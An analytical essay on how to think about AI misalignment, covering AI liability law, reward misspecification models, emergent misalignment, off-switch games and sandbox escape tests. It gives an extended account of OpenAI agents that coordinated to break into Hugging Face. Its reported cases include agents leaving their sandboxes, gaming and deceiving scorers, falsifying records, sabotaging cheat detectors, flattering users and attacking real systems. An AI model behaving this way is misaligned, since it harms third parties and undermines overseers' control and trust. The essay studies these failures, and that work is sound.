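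The chart helps with arguments about the pace of change, which the word "tool" does little to settle. But neither axis shows what goal an AI system is pursuing. Two systems could be equally powerful and face the same bottlenecks, while one did what people wanted and the other maximized a badly designed score.

### Who answers for a tool

The tool framing also appeals to lawyers because somebody always has to answer for a tool. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, complains of a "Skynet fallacy", the habit of picturing an AI catastrophe as a science-fiction revolt. He thinks this picture frightens people without showing them any realistic change in policy, though he does expect failures of alignment to cause catastrophe. A company that describes its product as a rebel may also be making an excuse for the harm the product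 causes.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, after the chatbot promised them a discount that did not exist. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

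California then turned the principle into a statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

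*AB 316* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that May, gives the reasoning behind the bill. The committee's staff wrote that AI systems are "tools used by human beings" and that a court only has to decide which humans should be responsible. But the analysis also describes tools that behave unpredictably and may deceive people to escape human control. It retells the racing boat story, which Clark used a few months later to explain his fear, and compares it to the sorcerer's apprentice.

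TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would come close to strict liability, which Aguirre wants for the most dangerous systems. The committee replied that the bill removed only one theoretical defence, which no defendant seemed to have used in California. The final text partly addresses TechNet's objection by stating that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The committee's summary of the earlier version lists no such exceptions.

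If the retailer sues the company that sold it the purchasing system, the vendor can't argue that the system over-ordered by itself, but these exceptions let it argue that the manager's instruction was careless or that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. The second argument becomes more plausible as systems become more autonomous, so it could partly restore the forbidden defence, which the legislature's analysts had expected the bill to block. The committee also conceded that an AI tool would one day act in a way that its owner did not want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice.

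The law helps even less if every retailer's system orders early and prices rise for all of them. Tenants have sued over software that allegedly helped landlords fix rents, but plaintiffs in such cases point to people who used the software to collude. If nobody colluded, it is hard to say whom to sue.

Holding people responsible does not require calling AI a tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that courts apply strict liability to the owners of dangerous animals, and that employers are liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work. Animals and employees act on their own, and the law still holds their owners and employers responsible. Clark could therefore call AI a creature and still support the statute. The argument from accountability is a good reason not to let people shift blame to the machine, but it does not settle what kind of thing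 the machine is.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack, in which agents running on its experimental models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies". It alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The next paragraph alleges that these models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks".

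The two passages are consistent, because Bonta needs both to make his case. If OpenAI knew that its models could act like adversaries, it should have expected an attack and guarded against one. Calling a machine an adversary normally draws attention away from the company, but here Bonta uses the machine's hostile behaviour as evidence against the company. He also describes that behaviour as a means of completing assigned tasks, so his adversary is not pursuing a cause of its own.

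Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI allegedly told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published both a technical report and an independent report. If the whole industry knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to claim surprise. But its reply is a reasonable argument for rules that bind every laboratory, which one lawsuit can't provide.

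Members of Congress have proposed such rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

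Unlike California's statute, which takes away an excuse, the federal draft would create a liability. Its wording also fits misalignment better than the tool framing does, because it treats a model as something that can act in ways nobody intended and still holds the developer responsible. Its reach would depend on whether a victim must show that the developer could have foreseen the model's action. If so, developers could make the same argument as the retailer's vendor.

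### Microsoft's code and Nadella's insider

Microsoft has combined the pictures of AI as tool and as creature. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes the draft, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

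Microsoft wants a tool, but a code of conduct makes sense only for a system that could act otherwise. The rule about failing a task addresses the behaviour Bonta alleges, in which models do harmful things to finish their work. It would also have stopped the racing boat, but only if someone had thought to forbid driving in circles. On shutdown, Microsoft still has to solve the off-switch problem that Arbital described.

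A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, 2026). He added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Google DeepMind's safety plan also compares a model to an insider, but one that might be a spy, whereas Nadella's insider could just as well be confused or tricked by an outsider.

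The retailer could likewise treat its purchasing system as it would a new buyer with access to the bank account, by limiting its spending, checking a sample of its orders and keeping the power to stop it. But a manager who catches a human buyer over-ordering can usually ask why and get a useful answer. Even if the system reported its orders accurately, those reports would not explain why it placed them.

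## Partly aligned systems

An AI system can be partly aligned in three ways. It may lack some human values (the retailer's purchasing system gives almost no weight to cost), follow human values only in some situations, or behave inconsistently in the same situation.

### Missing values, special situations and inconsistency

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes mild cases in which Claude models seemed to lack a value. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. One would expect such behavior from a system that gives too much weight to finishing its task and too little to other people's restrictions.

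Other systems behave well until the situation changes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into the computers of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Breaking in would have been right only in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incident as serious.

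Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates "pervasive" misalignment from the "context-dependent" kind. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. It makes a weaker claim about severe context-dependent misalignment, that the expected harm is low. The difference makes sense, because a tester can find a context-dependent problem only by thinking of the right context.

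A system can also behave well and badly in what looks like the same situation. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a single run would have a 79 per cent chance of missing the problem, and ten runs would have about a 10 per cent chance.

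It can be hard to tell inconsistency from dependence on the situation. Each of the 43 runs differed slightly, and some small event, such as an error message, might have triggered the model's bad behaviour every time it occurred. If so, the behaviour followed a rule that nobody had identified yet.

### Is a near miss good enough?

People disagree about how good the outcome would be if developers got an AI system's values almost right. Some expect it to be almost as good as success, while others expect it to be almost as bad as failure.

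Yudkowsky gave the pessimistic view in "Value is Fragile" (2009). He imagined an AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever, which most people would consider a worthless future. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) adds that even an accurate proxy can lead to gross misalignment when a system has enough possible actions. Its search may settle on a local optimum (a plan that no small change would improve) that is far from what people want.

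Katja Grace questioned this in 2022 by comparing human values to human faces. Faces are also complicated, and a face without a nose would be horrible, yet image generators trained on photographs draw convincing faces with noses. She argued that a system might learn human values equally well without anyone listing them.

An image generator produces typical faces, but a planner searches for whatever scores highest, which may be very unlike anything in its training data. Grace's example is therefore good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts stay reliable when a machine strongly optimises for them.

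A partly aligned system might be worse than a completely unaligned one. The humanoids in Williamson's story care about human safety and contentment but not about freedom, so they operate on the brains of unhappy people. A machine with no concern for people would have no reason to keep them alive in that condition.

### A score that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the pessimistic view mathematically and works out when it holds. In the model, people value *L* features of the world, and more of any feature is better. These people give a machine a score that counts only *J* of the features (*J* < *L*), and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the score. Resources are limited, so past a certain point it can increase one feature only by reducing another.

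"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers score the system only on revenue and engagement. At first the site improves, judged on all four features together. Later the gains level off, and then the site gets worse as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose to score.

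In a smaller example, a machine's owner values a situation at √x + √y, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of money spent on two things the owner wants. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The total budget is 100, and the machine's score counts only *x*. At the start, *x* is 10, *y* is 60 and the remaining 30 is unspent.

| Stage | x | y | Unspent | Value to the owner |
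|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 60 | 30 | 10.9 |
| The machine has spent the spare money | 40 | 60 | 0 | 14.07 |
| Best possible division | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 |
| The machine keeps taking from *y* | 90 | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |
| Nothing is left for *y* | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The machine first helps the owner and then harms them, but it increases *x* throughout. It isn't hostile to the owner and isn't specifically aiming to reduce *y*. An owner who judged it by its early results would trust it. The decline also starts slowly. Moving the first 40 units after the peak lowers the owner's utility by about 1.5, and moving the last ten lowers it by more than 2.6. The owner ends up worse off than at the start only when *y* has fallen below one unit.

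In this example the loss stops at 10 because spending on *y* cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the stronger result that, under two conditions, the machine will eventually push the owner's welfare below any given level. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one feature missing from the score can fall low enough to do that much damage, as a bank balance can when debt keeps growing. When both conditions hold, the result applies whichever features the designers leave out and however the machine searches.

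The same arithmetic helps to explain the dispute about near misses. If the machine's score includes *y* but gives it half the proper weight, the machine maximises √x + ½√y and settles at 80 and 20. This near miss is worth 13.4 to the owner, or 95 per cent of the best possible result. If the score is instead *x* + ½*y*, with the same half weight but no diminishing returns, moving a unit from *y* to *x* always raises the score, so the machine moves everything to *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares have this kind of system in mind when they say that a little concern for people would not save them.

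The result also depends on whether the things people value can replace one another. If the owner needs both *x* and *y*, so that the value is √x × √y, losing all of *y* reduces the value to zero. Yudkowsky's example of endless repetition assumes that variety is essential in this way. People who think a near miss would be tolerable usually assume that a lot of one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

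*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the model among works that consider limiting how powerfully a system optimises, and mentions experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues on what happens as that power increases. In 2022 Gao's team used one AI model in place of human judges and trained a second to imitate its ratings. They then selected answers that the second model rated highly, or trained a model to produce them. As optimisation increased, the first model's ratings of the answers rose and then fell, much as the owner's welfare does in the table.

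Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. Designers could prevent the machine from changing anything its score leaves out. In the example, it would then stop at 40 and 60, which is very nearly the best result. But designers would have to protect things they had failed to list, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. Alternatively, people could keep revising the score to count what matters most to them at the time. This works only if the machine doesn't waste what it takes, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. Some researchers hope to meet that last condition by making a machine uncertain about what people want.

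A person who expects an AI adversary will worry most about whether the system will let people change its goal. When the owner tries to revise the score at the peak, the system could still double *x* by preventing the change, and a capable planner would notice this. A person who expects accidents sees an owner who set a target and forgot about it, like Wiener's bottle manufacturer. The equations fit both stories because the basic model includes no attempt to interfere. An experiment could distinguish them by changing the score at the peak and checking whether the system accepts the change and whether it had hidden the fall in *y* beforehand.

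### Consistent and random errors

The machine in this example makes the same mistake every time. Real models often don't, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of their error is consistent. Their method uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0 to 1.

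Suppose a shop needs 100 crates a week. A purchasing system that orders 120 every week has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its error is 400 and its incoherence is 0. Another system orders 80 crates in half the weeks and 120 in the rest. Its average order is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is 400. Its error is also 400, and its incoherence is 1. A manager could correct the first system by subtracting 20 from every order, but that would not help the second.

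Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering difficult science questions, general knowledge questions and questions about how an AI should behave, as well as repairing real software. In most cases they ran each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

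The random share of the models' error grew as they took more steps of reasoning or action. This could be because harder questions need more steps, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

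Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This supports people who expect accidents. It also weakens the version of the treacherous turn in which a system keeps one hidden aim for years, since the models tested had trouble staying consistent within a single task.

People who expect a coherent adversary can fairly object that incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while total harm falls, and that it doesn't measure how dangerous the consistent part is. The questions had known right answers, and a model had little to gain by pursuing some other goal. The models also date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Companies have strong reasons to train agents to pursue goals consistently through long tasks, and that training could make a wrong goal as stable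 as a right one.

The researchers divide bias into a part that comes from the model failing to learn its training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. They believe their tasks had no serious error in the objective. Where there is one, they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink and this one doesn't. For example, a very capable purchasing system with a badly designed score would over-order very consistently.

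Averaging many attempts helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. When the researchers combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Safety testers could test for harmful behaviour in a similar way, by repeating a long task many times and checking whether the failures tend towards the same outcome. They would have to compare outcomes rather than methods, since a determined agent may use a different method each time. Averaging is more useful for diagnosis than as a safeguard, because an agent usually can't undo an action such as a payment and try again.

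### Emergent misalignment

In some experiments, training a model to behave harmfully on one narrow task also made it behave harmfully on many unrelated ones. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including some that favoured AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

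The misalignment seems to have depended on the apparent deception of the user, not on the flawed code alone. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a class, training produced almost no misaligned answers. They also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. On other subjects, this model gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise. Its good behaviour depended on the situation, and a tester who did not know the phrase would have had little chance of discovering this.

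Other teams soon reproduced the effect with training data other than code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the larger models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Very small models also gave them, but less than 10 per cent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity, which they compared to a "toxic persona", largely controlled the behaviour. Training on a few hundred good answers was enough to reverse it.

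Anthropic found in November 2025 that learning to cheat on programming tests, which ordinary training can reward by mistake, can lead to broader misalignment. After researchers let a model learn to cheat, it sabotaged code for detecting such cheating in about 12 per cent of trials. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared.

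These experiments alarm those who expect an adversary because a small error in training seems able to change a model's whole character. The internal pattern suggests that one cause produces many kinds of bad behaviour, and sabotaging a detector is what an opponent would do. Those who expect accidents can answer that most of GPT-4o's replies remained normal and that the damage was easy to repair. Talk of enslaving humans may also imitate villains in the training text, without any plan behind it.

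In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why emergent misalignment varies so much between questions. They varied the pace of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. A model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the unrelated questions.

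These results are evidence that the bad answers are not pure chance, since something already in the model helps determine where they appear. But the answers can share a cause without serving a shared goal. A nervous driver may brake too hard, miss exits and shout at passengers for one underlying reason without wanting any of those results. To find out whether such a model has a goal, researchers could give it long tasks in which bad behaviour can limit what it is able to do later. A model that only imitates a villain should be rude or reckless wherever the text prompts it, while a model with a harmful goal should sometimes pass up small chances to do harm to keep a larger one.

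### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its test sandbox

Companies usually run AI agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside. The researchers deliberately weaken a sandbox, give the model a routine job and leave something outside that would help it finish. The instructions don't give the model permission to go and get it.

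In these deliberately tempting tests, recent Claude models reached outside resources in a fifth to a third of cases. What they did next changed most. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent. For Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and the Claude 5.5 models, the share was between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent.

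Mythos 5.2 is therefore much better behaved than its predecessors by this measure, but not fully aligned. Anthropic is not certain what caused the improvement, but thinks that training on examples of limits and boundaries probably helped. The percentages come from scenarios that its researchers designed to invite bad behaviour, so they do not estimate how often such behaviour happens in everyday use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents of new models, tentatively agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model's risk from misalignment remains low.

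The accident reading has good support here. The outside resources helped with the assigned job, and the models may have treated a gap in the sandbox as permission. Telling them plainly what the limits were, and to stop and report when they lacked access, made them reach outside the sandbox 68 to 96 per cent less often, as one would expect of a careless but willing employee. In a separate account of Mythos 5.1's work inside the company, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored cases, and concluded that the aim was to complete the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal".

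The improvement would not reassure someone who expects a coherent adversary, because a system that recognises a test can score well without having changed its aims. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. On the adversary reading, the fall from 25.8 per cent to about 1 per cent shows how quickly the newer models learned to conceal their aims better than the older ones did.

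Two changes to the test would help decide between these readings. Researchers could leave something outside the sandbox that is useless for the job but would give the model more resources or freedom. Unlike a system seeking power, an overeager assistant should ignore it. Researchers could also compare how well the written limits work when the model's internal activity indicates that it suspects a test and when it doesn't. If they work equally well in both cases, concealment becomes a much less likely explanation.

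## Systems that cooperate toward the wrong goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its two players, a human and an assistant, are both scored by the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from what the human does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Alan Fern and colleagues and to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it as a model of safe AI. Norbert Wiener had warned of disasters when people and machines communicate incompletely about a shared purpose, and an assistance game assumes that their communication is incomplete.

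In the 2016 paper's main example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. If they think only about their own turn, they will make two staples. The robot will conclude that they want staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If they make one of each, the robot can infer that they value the two almost equally. It will make 50 of each, for a total of $51. The person gives up two cents on their own turn to teach the robot, which raises the total by about four dollars.

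People in an assistance game therefore have to be both informative and productive, and these aims can conflict. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies this conflict over many rounds. It gives fast methods that guarantee roughly 63 per cent of the best possible result in the long run, and proves that no fast method can guarantee more unless a widely held belief about computation is false. Experiments have been modest. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier ones mostly used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. Its own assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

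### Why a helpful machine would keep its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The person knows *U*, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

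If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything it considers possible. If it waits, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. The result is *U* or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of *U* or less than 0:

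E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting is therefore at least as good as the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might either help or do harm. Suppose it gives the action a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
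| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for an informed person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Omohundro's chess robot resisted shutdown because being switched off could only make it win fewer games. In the off-switch game, a person pressing the switch is evidence that the robot's plan was bad, and a robot that shares the person's goals benefits from that evidence. It would still protect itself from being switched off by lightning, because a lightning strike isn't evidence about its plan. Arbital had asked for an AI that wants its off switch to exist, and this robot meets that request, but only under the game's assumptions.

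### When deferring stops paying

The benefit of waiting disappears if the robot is certain, even if it is wrong. Suppose the robot in the example is sure that its action is worth 10, and it expects people to press the switch by mistake one time in 20. It values waiting at 9.5 and acting at 10, so it acts. Given the real odds, the action is still worth −2 on average. The robot is trying to help throughout, and it would treat an attempt to stop it as the person's error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot has no reason to defer to anyone less than perfectly rational if it thinks it knows *U* exactly.

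A person's mistakes also reduce the value of waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This falls below zero once the person is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A more confident robot tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it gives the action a 90 per cent chance of being good, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it stops deferring once the person is wrong more than about 18 per cent of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem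 so that one can calculate the robot's best choice for other patterns of belief and error.

Smitha Milli and three of the game's inventors showed in "Should Robots Be Obedient?" (2017) that a robot that infers what an imperfect person really wants can always do better than one that obeys every order. But this advantage depends on a good model of the person. Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2017) raises the more worrying objection that programmers may get that model wrong. If they leave out something people care about, the robot can't learn it however long it watches. It may become confident in the wrong goal and ignore its off switch because it believes that doing so is better for the person. Carey prefers a shutdown system that depends only on one small, carefully checked part of the program.

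On Arbital, Yudkowsky raised a related problem that he called "fully updated deference". The robot defers only because it is uncertain, so it no longer has a reason to defer once it has learned everything it thinks the person can teach it. This does no harm if the robot has learned correctly, but if it hasn't, people lose control of it when they need that control.

The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. If the retailer's manager approves an order without realising that it will use up the money for March, the purchasing system gains very little by waiting for approval.

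### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It thought this and several other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people who tried it before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

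A thumbs-up is a proxy objective. It usually means that an answer was useful, but it can also mean that the answer was pleasant to read. Millions of votes would average out random mistakes, but people tend to approve of being agreed with, so more votes reinforce that bias. Asimov's mind-reading robot Herbie likewise told everyone what they wanted to hear. An investigator looking for a hostile AI would have found nothing, because the update's fault was that it sided with users too readily.

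The problem continued after the withdrawal. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models later in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In another study, Cheng's team showed models a moral dispute from each side in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. The models were agreeing with whoever was asking, since a mistaken moral view would have led them to favour the same person each time.

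### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated mainly with one another. The best public account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

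OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into a piece of software by using one specified flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way, though they had not intended this. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but on 8 July one of them found a way to leave messages where others could read them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

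The agents worked out the correct answers to their tasks in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have just submitted their answers and passed.

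The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working login details for the site, and the next day hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. About 700 took part, including more than 90 per cent of those that had been active on the message board for several hours. Most of the important agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

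The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR used an AI model to label every motive expressed in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that stealing solutions was usually not the main one.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
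| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100. METR did not check these labels in detail, and it did most of its analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so its analysis may have made them look better than they were. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material, though METR says the report notes any important removals.

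### How the agents worked together

One agent became a manager. It inherited notes from the agent that had started the message board, divided the research into projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with the manager. The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment that let one agent put a hold on a job or veto another's plan. After some cases of mistaken identity, they started signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

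Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. The group wanted to know what happened when an agent submitted its work, but an agent stopped running once it submitted, so it couldn't report back. Recruiters therefore looked for agents that were nearly out of computing budget, or that believed they had already disqualified themselves, and pressed them to run risky experiments for everyone else. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then concluded that its prospects were probably worthless and wrote "Sacrifice rational." METR saw no sign of agents using the others' work without contributing.

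Many agents recognised that they were doing something they should not. One judged that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because the activity was malicious. METR searched for agents that considered warning a human and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

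The agents did ask one another for permission. One found that it could send email from a computer the group had broken into, and considered writing to a researcher to request access to some data. It asked the other agents for consent on their message board. The agent that had found the Hugging Face login details vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The first agent was unsure about an action, proposed it, waited and accepted the answer, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want from a robot. But it deferred to other agents engaged in the same attack. An assistance game assumes that the machine already knows whom it is assisting, and these agents had apparently come to treat the board as an authority.

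### Faulty tools, rebels or a misdirected team

There is good evidence for treating the incident as a failure of tools and their owners. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it was not ordinary misuse. But OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, isolated them badly and, for GPT-5.6 Sol at least, switched off the filters that normally block hacking. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. California makes a similar case in its lawsuit against the company. These failures have practical remedies, and better isolation alone might have prevented the attack.

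The tool account is weaker at explaining how the agents behaved once they were loose. They recruited volunteers and voted on whether an email would be ethical, which faulty machines do not usually do. Fixing the one route they had used to communicate would also not have been enough, since METR learned that they had found several others and that OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since at least May.

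Someone who sees a rebellion can point to this persistence and to the agents' attempts to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. Instrumental convergence also predicts the agents' interest in computers and login details. But the false entries METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. They rarely discussed hiding from people. They neither tried to free themselves nor expressed any grievance, and several that lost access to Hugging Face decided to wait. The evidence is limited because METR could not study the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or ask what they would have done if the stakes had been higher.

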